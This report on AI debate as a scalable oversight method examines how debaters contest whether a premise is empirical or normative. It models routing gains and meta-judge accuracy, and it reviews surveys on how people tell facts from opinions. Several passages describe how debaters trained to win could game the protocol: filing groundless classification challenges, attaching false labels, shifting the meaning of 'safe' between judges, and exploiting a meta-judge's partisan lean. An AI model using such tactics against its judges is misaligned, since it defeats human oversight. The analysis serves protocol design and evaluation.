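# Resolving disputes over whether a premise in an AI debate is empirical or normative

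## How a premise's label comes to be disputed in a debate with two judges

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a judge who knows less than either of them reads the argument and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, and their basic version has a single judge. But a debate about policy usually depends partly on claims about how the world is and partly on claims about what people ought to accept, and a designer might reasonably want a different judge for each. The debaters can then also dispute which kind of claim a given sentence makes.

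### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, honest argument should be the winning strategy, though they treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

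A weak judge can handle a large question because the debaters narrow it to a small one. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. The first debater gives a total for the whole range and a total for its lower half. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the second debater points to that half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to follow some addition and check whether that number is prime. The debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is informative because a strong opponent would have picked a more damaging one if it existed.

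The first experiment was much simpler than this. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues used a weak image classifier to judge debates about handwritten digits. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels, one honest and the other committed in advance to a false digit. Debate in natural language between AI systems is still unreliable. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in June 2026, Irving said current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before accuracy declines. An argument about labels would have to fit within that limit until models can sustain longer debates.

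### Premises of fact and premises of value

Suppose two AIs are debating whether a regulator should permit a pesticide. After a few exchanges, they have narrowed their disagreement to the water supply, and the debater arguing for the permit says that "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe". This is a premise, meaning a subclaim that a debater relies on and that a judge can accept or reject.

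An empirical premise is a claim about how the world is, which evidence could in principle settle. "A lifetime of drinking this water causes less than one extra case of liver disease per million people" is empirical, even if the study would be very hard to run. A normative premise is a claim about what is good or acceptable, or what someone ought to do, such as "one extra case per million is acceptable in exchange for the larger harvest". The sentence about 5 micrograms is a mixed premise because it combines an empirical claim, that the residue does little harm, with a normative one, that so little harm is tolerable.

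Premises that mix facts and values are probably common. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argue that human values are so entangled with facts that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a machine-learning model. Even answers to a simple question, such as whether one outcome is "better or worse" than another, have both a factual and a value-laden part.

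Yet at least one detailed plan for using debate depends on separating empirical questions from normative ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use for research inside an AI company. They restrict the domain to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". Their case relies partly on people having less systematic bias on the remaining questions. The developer would also log and monitor researchers' exchanges with the system, partly to keep the questions within scope, so someone would have to decide which questions involve value judgements.

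That decision looks harder than it sounds in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues include in the domain a sample question about which decision rule is "appropriate" for storing context in a piece of software. The question is empirical if there is an agreed goal, such as speed. If there isn't, a debater can fairly object that "appropriate" depends on an unstated choice about what matters. Monitoring the incoming questions would not catch this either, since a value judgement can first appear several moves into a debate on a question that passed the filter. In a post presenting the same sketch, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests that better protocols might let debaters block types of claim on which humans are likely to be systematically wrong. If value claims were one of those types, the right to block them would give debaters a reason to argue about labels.

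### What Irving has said about normative questions

Irving has gone further than the safety case sketch in supporting debate about values, though with some large conditions. *AI safety via debate* (2018) concedes that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. The worry is that a human judge who starts with a mistaken moral sentiment may not let an argument change it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later that year, questions more broadly whether debate's central assumption holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check.

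Irving went further in a 2019 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. He said a good debate on "what should we do?" would have to address why actions are good, and so would involve ethics and metaethics as well as strategy. On that view, debate cannot exclude values, at least on the questions people most want answered.

Irving said that testing whether such a debate worked requires some source of truth, and he described two ways to get one. The first uses a pair of résumés that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race. Nobody needs to know how good the applicant is to be confident that the name should make no difference, so a debater who wins by exploiting the name has shown that the debate failed. The second uses two experts who agree on an answer. A coin toss decides which of them must argue for the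 opposite, and the experimenter sees whether the liar wins. Both designs work only where part of the normative answer is already beyond serious dispute, which is not true of the acceptable level of pesticide in drinking water.

For questions on which people disagree too much, Irving wanted the debate to return the answer "nobody knows yet", and he wanted a debater to be able to win by giving that answer. Irving and Askell add that a system facing such a disagreement can usually fall back on inaction or on further human deliberation. Irving acknowledged that his approach assumes people can take their time over ethical decisions, which a driver whose brakes have failed cannot do.

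### Two judges and a label

The alternative to excluding value claims is to give them a judge of their own. A debate with two judges would run as follows.

1. A debater, the asserter, states a premise and attaches a label to it, "empirical" or "normative".
2. The opponent either accepts the label or contests it. A formal objection that the premise carries the wrong label is a classification challenge, and the debater who files it is the challenger.
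3. An unchallenged premise goes to the judge that its label names, the empirical judge or the normative judge. After a challenge, some rule has to settle where the premise goes.
4. The judge who receives the premise hears both debaters on it and accepts or rejects it.
5. The rulings on all the contested premises together determine who wins the debate.

The last step can go wrong even when every ruling is sensible. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving mentioned a known puzzle about voting, in which a group of perfectly rational voters can accept A, accept B, and reject C, although A and B together imply C. A similar problem seems possible when two judges each see half of an argument. The empirical judge finds that the residue causes one extra case per million and the normative judge finds one case per million acceptable, so the permit is granted, though either judge might have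 refused it after hearing the whole argument.

UK AISI warns that a debater might define one term differently in different subclaims, producing an argument that looks valid but isn't. It also warns that judges who see only the end points of a debate might miss this. For example, a debater could use "safe" to mean "without measurable effect" before the empirical judge and "acceptable" before the normative one. Having separate judges would presumably make the switch harder to spot.

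### What the label is worth

If the toxicology studies at 5 micrograms per litre are reassuring, the asserter in the pesticide debate will want the label "empirical", because the empirical judge will look at those studies. The challenger will prefer the normative judge, who will ask who bears the remaining risk, whether they agreed to it and what they get in return. Both debaters can take their sides honestly, because the premise contains both an empirical claim and a normative one.

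Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Say the empirical judge would accept the premise with probability q_E = 0.8 and the normative judge with probability q_N = 0.4. Say also that the asserter wins the debate with probability w_1 = 0.75 if the premise stands and w_0 = 0.25 if it falls. The asserter's overall chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 before the empirical judge, and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45 before the normative judge. The difference, 0.20, is the routing gain, G: the amount by which a debater's chance of winning rises when a premise goes to the judge that this debater prefers. In general, for an asserter who prefers the empirical judge,

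G = (q_E − q_N) × (w_1 − w_0).

Because the game is zero-sum, G is the same for both debaters. The challenger wins with probability 0.35 before the empirical judge and 0.55 before the normative judge, so moving the premise to the normative judge is also worth 0.20 to the challenger. The more a label helps one debater, the stronger the other's incentive to dispute it.

The second factor in the formula measures how much of the debate depends on the premise. Buhl and colleagues describe debate as typically recursive, with the debaters focusing on one sub-problem after another and the human judges ruling only on the last. In the limiting case, that last premise decides the whole debate, so w_1 is 1, w_0 is 0, and G in the example doubles to 0.40. This narrowing lets a weak judge handle a big question, but it also raises the value of choosing the judge.

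The formula does not depend on whether the label is correct. Suppose the asserter drops the word "safe" and claims only that no study has found a rise in disease at 5 micrograms per litre. That premise is empirical, so a challenge to its label would be groundless, meaning that the label is correct. But if the normative judge is less familiar with toxicology, or more easily moved by the thought of children drinking the water, q_N will still be lower than q_E and the challenger will still gain from moving the premise. If challenges carry no penalty and sometimes succeed, a debater trained purely to win should learn to file groundless ones. When a groundless challenge succeeds, the wrong kind of judge decides the premise, which is called misrouting. An asserter can also cause misrouting by attaching a false label and hoping that it goes unchallenged.

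The size of G with real judges is unknown, but some indirect evidence suggests that a judge's own knowledge matters a good deal. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show simple oversight protocols working. They concluded that the results were probably good partly because the human evaluators knew things the models did not. If that carries over to debate, two judges with different backgrounds could easily reach different verdicts on the same premise.

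Irving wants debates to end sometimes in "nobody knows yet", and allowing that answer may raise G further. In the pesticide case, if the product stays off the market until someone settles the matter, delay gives the opponent of the permit most of what it wants. The normative judge is more likely than the other judge to order a delay. If the pesticide were already in use, delay would favour the other side.

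### What a dispute costs, and how to compare the rules

Hearing a premise takes time c_E if the empirical judge does it and c_N if the normative judge does. A designer can also appoint a meta-judge, a third judge who rules only on the label. Each of the meta-judge's rulings takes time c_M and is right with probability a, the meta-judge's accuracy. It is not obvious which label is right for a mixed premise, so a meta-judge would need a convention, such as going by the part of the premise that the debaters dispute.

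| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value in the pesticide debate |
|---|---|---|
| G | Routing gain: rise in a debater's chance of winning when the premise goes to its preferred judge | 0.20 |
| c_E | Time for the empirical judge to hear the premise | 30 minutes |
| c_N | Time for the normative judge to hear the premise | 45 minutes |
| c_M | Time for the meta-judge to rule on the label | 10 minutes |
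| a | Chance that the meta-judge's ruling is right | 0.8 |

If nobody disputes its label, the premise about residues takes 30 minutes of judge time under one label and 45 under the other. This time matters because training requires many debates. Irving and colleagues expected that judging them all would take too much human time, so they proposed training a model on human verdicts to judge most of them. Two judges would need two such models and a meta-judge would need a third, each trained on its own set of human rulings.

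A designer has at least five ways to settle a contested label: split the premise, send it to both judges, ask a meta-judge, penalise whoever loses the challenge, or default to the normative judge. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested any of them in AI debate. The closest work is UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a theoretical proposal from May 2025. In it, one debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may pick out a class of questions and overwrite the human judge's answers to them, as long as the class makes up at most a small fraction ε of all questions. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds up even when any such fraction of the answers is wrong.

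Bob has power over answers, not labels, but one difficulty that UK AISI raises probably applies to labels too. A fraction of questions depends on which questions are counted, and those that people ordinarily face may be very different from those that trained debaters steer towards. Likewise, premises with a doubtful label could be rare in everyday talk but still dominate debates between systems that have learned how useful a doubtful label is.

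A direct test would not be hard to design using Irving's second method. Two experts who agree that a premise is empirical would debate its label, with a coin toss deciding which of them must argue that it is normative. Counting how often the meta-judge believes the wrong expert would measure *a* for a human meta-judge. Until someone runs this test, the evidence has to come from debate experiments without labels, studies of how people tell facts from values, and courts and similar bodies. Any conclusion about AI debate drawn from these sources is an inference.

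This report compares the rules on two measures. The incentive to game is how much a debater can expect to gain under a rule from a false label, a groundless challenge or slanted wording. Judge effort is the total judge time a debate uses, including time spent on labels. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, refusing to hear any challenge adds nothing to judge effort, but it lets the debater who asserts a premise choose its judge.

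## Which premises are hard to classify, and how often people and models get them wrong

Most sentences in a debate are easy to label. "The river is 40 kilometres long" clearly belongs with the empirical judge, and "children deserve clean water" with the normative one. But there are at least six kinds of premise that an honest and competent person could hesitate to classify. Some of these premises mix empirical and normative claims, while others only appear to.

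### Six kinds of hard case

Some words describe and evaluate at once. A debater who says that testing the pesticide on dogs was cruel is making a claim about how much the dogs suffered and what the testers knew, and is also condemning the tests. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such words thick, and call words like "good" and "wrong", which evaluate without describing much, thin. "Safe" is thick too. Some philosophers think a thick word can always be replaced with a description plus a separate evaluation, such as "the tests caused severe pain, and they were wrong". Hilary Putnam thought this impossible. Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused severe pain without being cruel, and attempts to fix the description tend to reintroduce an evaluation, as in "needless" or "excessive" pain. If Putnam was right, there is no neutral wording of the premise for an empirical judge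 to rule on, and one of the debaters will always have some grounds for calling the wording slanted.

Other premises are hard to classify because they depend on an unstated threshold. "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017" was one of the factual statements in Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), a survey that asked Americans to tell facts from opinions. A map can show how much territory ISIS lost, but not how large a loss counts as significant. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, reused the statement in their own survey and later conceded that it was borderline. They still scored it as factual, because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017 and hardly anyone could call that insignificant. Of the 129 respondents who labelled the other eleven statements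 correctly, only seven called this one an opinion. An unstated threshold therefore seems to cause little trouble when the true figure is far above any threshold a reasonable person would choose. If ISIS had lost 15%, the same sentence could have led to a real dispute about values.

A premise that looks empirical can also depend on values, even when no word in it is evaluative. The evidence for a claim like "This residue causes cancer in humans" is never complete, so a judge has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner set out the argument in 1953, and Heather Douglas later extended it to choices scientists make earlier in their work, such as how to read an ambiguous tissue sample.

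Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, discusses this problem for toxic chemicals. A false positive means condemning a harmless substance, which harms its makers and their customers, while a false negative leaves people exposed to a harmful one. Researchers mostly guard against false positives, to avoid adding false claims to the stock of knowledge, but public health officials worry more about false negatives. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. Suppose (the number is invented) that rats fed the residue develop more tumours than rats that weren't, and that chance would produce a difference at least this large 8% of the time if the residue were harmless. A judge who uses the 5% cutoff will call the study negative and a judge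 who accepts 10% will call it positive, even though they agree about what happened to the rats.

Cranor compares such cutoffs to burdens of proof in law. When a defendant pleads insanity, the same evidence can lead to different verdicts because jurisdictions differ on who has to prove what and how firmly. He roughly equates the 5% cutoff with proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". That comparison is loose, since the 5% is not the probability that the finding is false, but his main point does not rest on it. Besides choosing a cutoff, someone has to decide how to weigh positive studies against negative ones, and whether harm from swallowing a chemical is evidence that breathing it is harmful too.

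One reply is that the empirical judge should report the data, or a probability, and let someone else decide how much is enough. Cranor considers a version of this and objects that the report would be nearly unintelligible outside a small circle of experts. He adds that even tumour counts can be controversial. The first objection may be weaker in AI debate, where the debaters are there to explain technical material to a weak judge, but the second would still apply.

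Predictions raise a different problem, because nobody can check them yet. Pew Research Center classed "Applying additional scrutiny to Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the U.S." as borderline because the results of such a policy are not yet known. For a study of persuasion, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) instructed their labelling model to count predictive claims as factual. That convention is better for AI debate, since evidence could in principle settle a prediction. Still, two careful teams chose differently, and two meta-judges without a written rule might do the same.

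Reports of what people value are empirical, even though they sound normative. A good survey could settle the claim that "most people in this valley would refuse a risk of one extra case per million". For *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked participants whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether most other people would. Twelve of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. The saying is an opinion, but it is a fact that twelve people agreed with it. In a debate, the asserter may prove that residents find a risk unacceptable and then treat this as proof that the risk is unacceptable.

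Last, some "should" claims only recommend a means to an end that both sides accept. If both debaters want to keep residues out of the river, "farmers should spray in dry weather" is a claim about run-off, which a field trial could test. A statement classed as an opinion can also be partly empirical. Pew Research Center counted as an opinion the statement that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy". Economists could test much of this if someone defined a healthy economy, and the 26% of respondents who called it factual may have had this in mind.

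### Two tests, and where they fail

Two tests help with many of these cases. If people who shared all their values would still disagree about the premise, the disagreement seems to be about facts. If no observation could settle the premise, it is probably normative.

| Kind of premise | Example | Could people who share all their values still disagree? | Could an observation settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
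| Thick word | "Testing on dogs was cruel" | Yes, about how much the dogs suffered | Only for people who agree on what counts as cruel |
| Hidden threshold | "Residues rose significantly" | Yes, about the size of the rise | Only once someone says how much is significant |
| Evidence standard | "The residue causes cancer in humans" | Yes, about what the studies show | In principle, but the judge must rule on incomplete evidence |
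| Prediction | "Sales will double in five years" | Yes, about future demand | Yes, in five years |
| Report of values | "Most residents would refuse this risk" | Yes, about what residents think | Yes, with a good survey |
| Means to an agreed end | "Farmers should spray in dry weather" | Yes, about whether it keeps residues low | Yes, with a field trial |

The answer to the question about shared values is yes in every row. The question reliably detects a factual component but doesn't show whether there is also a normative one, so a meta-judge who relied on it would call every mixed premise empirical, which would favor one of the debaters. It helps a little to ask the reverse, whether people who accepted all the same evidence would still disagree. They could disagree about "cruel", "significantly" and the cancer claim because their values differ. But two forecasters with the same evidence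 can also disagree about next year's sales, even if they share the same values.

The test can also fail on a purely normative premise. Two people who care equally about harvests and health might disagree about whether one extra case per million is acceptable, only because one of them has thought harder about it. The meta-judge would then conclude that the premise was empirical. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because no two people share all their values and the meta-judge has to imagine a pair who do.

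The question about observation separates the cases better, but a debater can manipulate it with a definition. If the asserter stipulates that "safe" means "fewer than two extra cases per million", a study could settle whether the residue is safe, so the premise passes as empirical even though no judge has ruled on the value judgement in the definition. A challenger can argue that the same premise isn't empirical because nobody will ever follow a million people for a lifetime, which is why the test has to keep the words "in principle". No observation settles whether a number is prime, and the claim isn't normative either, so a designer would need to say explicitly that mathematical premises go to the empirical judge.

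### Whether facts and values need separating completely

Cranor criticizes the science court, a proposed tribunal that would rule only on the scientific part of a policy dispute. Allan Mazur ran trials of the idea. Cranor argues that the problem is larger than a few awkward words, because for chemicals that may cause cancer it is difficult and often impossible to separate facts from policy judgements and still tell the public anything useful. He would have people assess whole packages of data, a standard of evidence and a policy. If he is right, and if AI debates turn on similar questions, then it is a mistake to send premises to two judges at all.

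Only the values that the debaters dispute need to be separated from a premise before it is routed to a judge. Every toxicology study assumes that liver disease is bad, for example, and no debater will contest that. If both debaters accept the 5% cutoff, the empirical judge can apply it, and the label "empirical" accurately describes their dispute. If one of them rejects the cutoff, the standard of proof becomes a separate normative premise.

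Cranor partly concedes this, allowing that separation works for many disputes and that carcinogens may be unrepresentative. He expects trouble where the facts are uncertain and at the frontier of knowledge, where mistakes have different consequences than in ordinary research, where science's strict standards favour one political side, and where speed matters. Many of the questions people would want AI debate for probably meet several of those conditions.

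On balance the reply seems right about what a label has to do, but it has two weaknesses in this setting. First, debaters choose what to dispute. Human experts may leave a conventional cutoff alone because quibbling would embarrass them, whereas a system trained to win would presumably contest it whenever that helped it win. Second, both debaters may share values that the public does not. Two copies of one model might both take the standards of research science for granted. Cranor points out that those standards usually favour the status quo, because a substance already on sale stays on sale until somebody proves harm. If neither copy objected to the standards, the normative judge would never hear about the issue. A debate with a single judge has the same problem, but a designer who added a normative judge might wrongly believe it was solved.

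### How well the public tells facts from opinions

The best direct evidence on labelling comes from surveys of people with no training in it. In early 2018, Pew Research Center showed 5,035 American adults twelve statements about politics and current events: five factual statements, five opinions and the two borderline ones, about scrutiny of Muslim Americans and about voter fraud. The instructions defined a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it was accurate. They defined an opinion as a statement based on the speaker's values and beliefs that evidence could not definitively settle.

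For each of the ten clear statements, a majority of respondents chose the right label. The majorities ranged from 54%, for "Immigrants who are in the U.S. illegally have some rights under the Constitution", to 80%, for "Abortion should be legal in most cases". But only 26% of respondents got all five factual statements right, and 35% got all five opinions right.

The borderline statements have no right answer, so they cannot provide an error rate, but they do suggest how ordinary people would label mixed premises. Respondents mostly called them opinions, with 74% doing so for the prediction about terrorism and 66% for "Voter fraud across the U.S. has undermined the results of our elections". Pew Research Center classed the second as borderline because "undermined" is vague. It could mean that fraud changed who won, or only that it damaged trust.

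Mettler and Mondak repeated ten of these statements, and added two of their own, in a 2019 YouGov survey of roughly 2,500 people. They pointed out that flipping a coin would get half the answers right, so an average near 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Their respondents averaged 59.9% over all twelve statements, and 45.7% of them did no better than chance. After allowing for guessing, Mettler and Mondak attributed 26.9% of responses to real accuracy, 28.5% to errors that favoured the respondent's party, and 44.6% to other errors, which they think were mostly guesses.

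When people make partisan errors, they tend to treat their own side's claims as facts and the other side's as opinions. In Pew Research Center's data, 89% of Democrats but only 63% of Republicans recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, while 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called an opinion about the minimum wage factual. Mettler and Mondak found that the tendency grew with partisan hostility, which they measured by comparing how warmly each respondent felt towards leading Democrats and leading Republicans. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair also note that several studies have found that political preferences influence whether people label a statement as fact or opinion.

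Respondents who knew more about civics and current events, scored higher on cognitive ability or had more education made fewer random mistakes, but hardly fewer partisan ones. This suggests that choosing clever, well-informed people as meta-judges would reduce random error but do little about partisan bias.

Respondents also seem to have called statements opinions because they thought them false. Those who wrongly called a factual statement an opinion usually disagreed with it, and those who called a statement factual overwhelmingly thought it accurate. Pew Research Center found that 69% of people who called the voter fraud statement an opinion disagreed with it. Mettler and Mondak included one statement that was checkable and wrong, "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old", and only 26% of respondents labelled it as a statement of fact. They suspect that many people reasoned that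 anyone who believed it was mistaken but entitled to an opinion. A meta-judge could make the same mistake in a debate by calling an empirical premise normative because a strong rebuttal made it seem false.

Unlike most of the other evidence, these surveys measure classification itself, but under conditions very different from a debate. Respondents saw one sentence at a time, with no argument about the label and little reason to try hard. A trained meta-judge should do better. But Pew Research Center tried to choose ten statements that clearly belonged to one category, while debaters would look for premises whose category is unclear.

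### Annotators and language models

Research on labelled text comes closer to what a trained meta-judge would do. Chen and colleagues took 2,262 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it, and used the language model GPT-5.1 to sort them into propositions of fact, value and policy. A policy proposition recommends a course of action, so both value and policy would normally count as normative here. Many posts mixed the types, so the model was told to label the claim the poster was ultimately defending. It labelled 28.0% of the posts as fact, 44.7% as value and 27.3% as policy.

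To check the labels, two members of the research team independently sorted 100 posts by hand. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.450, where 0 means two people agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. If they used each of the three labels about as often as GPT-5.1 did, they agreed on roughly 64 of the 100 posts. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.454 with one annotator and 0.683 with the other, so it agreed with the first about as much as the annotators agreed with each other, and with the second more.

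Agreement is not accuracy, but a rough calculation links them. Suppose each post has a correct label, each annotator finds it with probability *a*, and mistakes are independent and fall equally on the two wrong labels. The chance that two annotators agree is then

a² + (1 − a)²/2,

which comes to 0.64 when *a* is about 0.79. If the annotators were not equally good, the three kappas fit accuracies of roughly 70% for one annotator, 88% for the other and 89% for GPT-5.1. A sample of 100 posts cannot support much precision, and people and models probably share some mistakes, which would make these figures too high. Merging value with policy would push the other way, because a disagreement between those two labels would no longer count.

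Chen and colleagues also had a second model, GLM-5.2, label the whole collection, and its kappa with GPT-5.1 was 0.751. This doesn't show that models label more reliably than people do, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. In the main part of the study, where eight models judged whether a reply would change the poster's mind, the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

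The instructions given to GPT-5.1 show that classification can depend on convention. They included "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers" as an example of a factual claim. Saying "safer than" instead of "safe" avoids the question of how safe is safe enough. The instructions also classified "GMO foods are harmful to human health" as factual, although "harmful" leaves open how much harm is worth worrying about. A different team could reasonably have called that claim mixed.

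In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models answer empirical and normative questions differently, not whether they can classify them. They wrote 697 scenarios in which two candidates have identical qualifications but differ in characteristics such as race, gender or class. They asked each model who was *likely* to come out ahead and, separately, who *should*. A model that keeps the questions apart might predict discrimination in answer to "likely" and treat the candidates equally in answer to "should". The score is the share of equal answers to the "should" question minus the share of equal answers to the "likely" question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or about zero when the "should" question no longer forced it to pick one candidate.

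No model in that study had to classify a sentence as empirical or normative. A human annotator agreed with the judging model almost perfectly (kappa 0.978 on 720 answers), but the annotator was one of the study's authors and checked only which candidate each answer favoured, so that figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of *a*.

In a simplified version of the questions, removing single cue words such as "should" and "likely" shifted a model's average score by as much as 0.46 and changed the ranking of the models, but never made a positive average negative. If a model acting as meta-judge depended on such cues to the same degree, a debater could influence a premise's label by adding or deleting a "should".

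Research on the internal activity of language models suggests a possible reason for bias in how they label premises. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 175 value statements. The main direction along which its internal activity varied had a correlation of 0.89 with its verdicts. That direction was almost identical (a correlation of 0.995) to the one that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. Pushing the model's activity along the shared direction changed its answers to factual questions, and it gave reasons that fit the new answers. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary by saying that *i* comes before *h*.

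If a model represents "good" and "true" so similarly, it might label the values it endorses as facts, much as partisans do. Lu and colleagues did not test this. Both of their tasks involve agreeing or disagreeing, so part of the overlap may just reflect agreement.

Disagreement among people is a weak clue to whether a premise is empirical or normative. Nguyen and colleagues scored 1,602 statements labelled as facts and 2,805 labelled as opinions on how widely people agreed about each one and how well they predicted that agreement. Facts scored only 9.38 points higher on a 100-point scale. A meta-judge who treated controversy as a sign that a premise is normative would often be wrong.

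It may be easier to predict which premises people will label differently. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained models to predict where people would disagree when tagging arguments with the values behind them, such as achievement or personal security. The best model reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Models that predicted each person's tags and then compared them did worse than random. The taggers were identifying values rather than separating facts from values, but a designer might be able to use a similar model to find the hard labels before any debater contests them.

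### How accurate a meta-judge might be

For premises that debaters actually contest, a defensible range for the meta-judge's accuracy is about 0.6 to 0.85. The bottom of the range is roughly what untrained people achieved on mostly clear statements. Training would raise accuracy, but the debaters' preference for doubtful premises would lower it again. The top is a little below the best figures implied by Chen and colleagues' work, in which annotators had written definitions and no opponent trying to mislead them. The value of 0.8 in the pesticide example is therefore somewhat optimistic. The range is inferred from other settings, and for mixed premises it assumes that the meta-judge already has a convention to follow.

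The average also doesn't show whether the errors lean to one side, which matters more to a debater. In the pesticide debate, getting the preferred judge is worth G = 0.20. If the meta-judge is right 80% of the time about every kind of premise, a groundless challenge succeeds with probability 0.2 and is worth 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the challenger. If the meta-judge instead leans towards "normative", and is right about 95% of normative premises but only 65% of empirical ones, its average over equal numbers of each is still 80%. But a groundless challenge to an "empirical" label is now worth 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07, and one to a "normative" label only 0.01. Debaters choose which labels to challenge, so they would learn to attack correct "empirical" labels, and the meta-judge's accuracy on the cases that came up would be close to 65%.

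Random errors also tend to cancel out over many debates, since they help each side about equally often. Errors that consistently favour one judge help whichever side prefers that judge, and a system trained on the results would learn to take that side's positions.

Adding meta-judges works well only against random error. If three independent meta-judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But only 26% of respondents labeled the statement about the age of the Earth correctly, so a majority of three people drawn at random would be right about 17% of the time.

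It is not clear that people generally favor one label. In Pew Research Center's survey, respondents called factual statements opinions 32% of the time on average, and called opinions factual 26% of the time. When Mettler and Mondak used the same ten statements, respondents did about equally well on both kinds. The lean towards "opinion" on the two borderline statements was much larger, and the partisan lean appeared in both surveys. A debater who knew the meta-judge's politics could exploit the partisan lean. On the statement about Obama's birthplace, 37% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats failed to choose "factual". If meta-judges erred at those rates, a groundless challenge to that statement would succeed more than three times as often before a Republican as before a Democrat.

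## Splitting the premise into a factual part and a value part

The debaters could write down the factual claim and the value claim in "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe" separately and let each judge rule on the claim it is suited to assess, instead of arguing over whether the whole premise is empirical or normative.

### How a split would work

Under this rule the challenger can't simply object to a label. It has to propose a rewrite of the premise, which the asserter then accepts or amends. For the pesticide premise, the debaters might end up with three sentences:

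- Factual part: "A lifetime of drinking this water causes less than one extra case of liver disease per million people."
- Value part: "One extra case per million is acceptable in exchange for the larger harvest."
- Linking definition: "'Safe' means that the risk is below the acceptable level."

The empirical judge hears the factual part and the normative judge hears the value part. If both judges accept their parts and the definition stands, the original premise follows, and the debate continues as if one judge had accepted it. If either judge rejects a part, the premise fails. If the debaters concede a part, no judge needs to hear it.

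Splitting the premise changes each debater's chance of winning. When one judge ruled on the whole premise, the asserter won with probability 0.65 if the judge was empirical and 0.45 if the judge was normative. Suppose the empirical judge would accept the factual part with probability 0.8, and the normative judge, who no longer has to be persuaded about toxicology, would accept the value part with probability 0.6. If the two rulings are independent, both parts are accepted with probability 0.48, and the asserter wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.49. This is 0.16 lower than with the empirical judge alone, so the split removes most of the 0.20 advantage the asserter had from sending the whole premise to the empirical judge instead of the normative one.

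It is also unclear which judge should rule on the linking definition. An empirical judge could check how regulators use "safe", but the challenger can reply that water isn't safe if the risk falls mainly on infants, or if the residents never agreed to it, however low the average risk. That objection is about what "safe" ought to require in a permit decision, so the debaters are again disputing whether a sentence is empirical or normative, though the sentence is now shorter.

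They can sometimes avoid the problem by dropping the word. The regulator has to decide whether to grant a permit, so the link could be the plainly normative sentence "if the risk is below the acceptable level, the water supply is no reason to refuse the permit". *The Separation of Facts and Values* (Kantrowitz, 1995) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper on the general point that a policy proposal never follows from a fact alone, so somebody has to add a normative statement. If a premise supports a recommendation, a complete split will therefore always leave at least one sentence for the normative judge. A designer could send every linking sentence to that judge, but the challenger could then use the link to reopen the value part before the same judge.

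### The science court

The nearest precedent for splitting is the science court, the tribunal that Cranor criticises. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed it in 1967. He thought that many public decisions mixed unsettled science with political and moral choices. He distrusted the usual remedy, a committee of scientific advisers, because the members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific question from the political one and the judge from the advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges.

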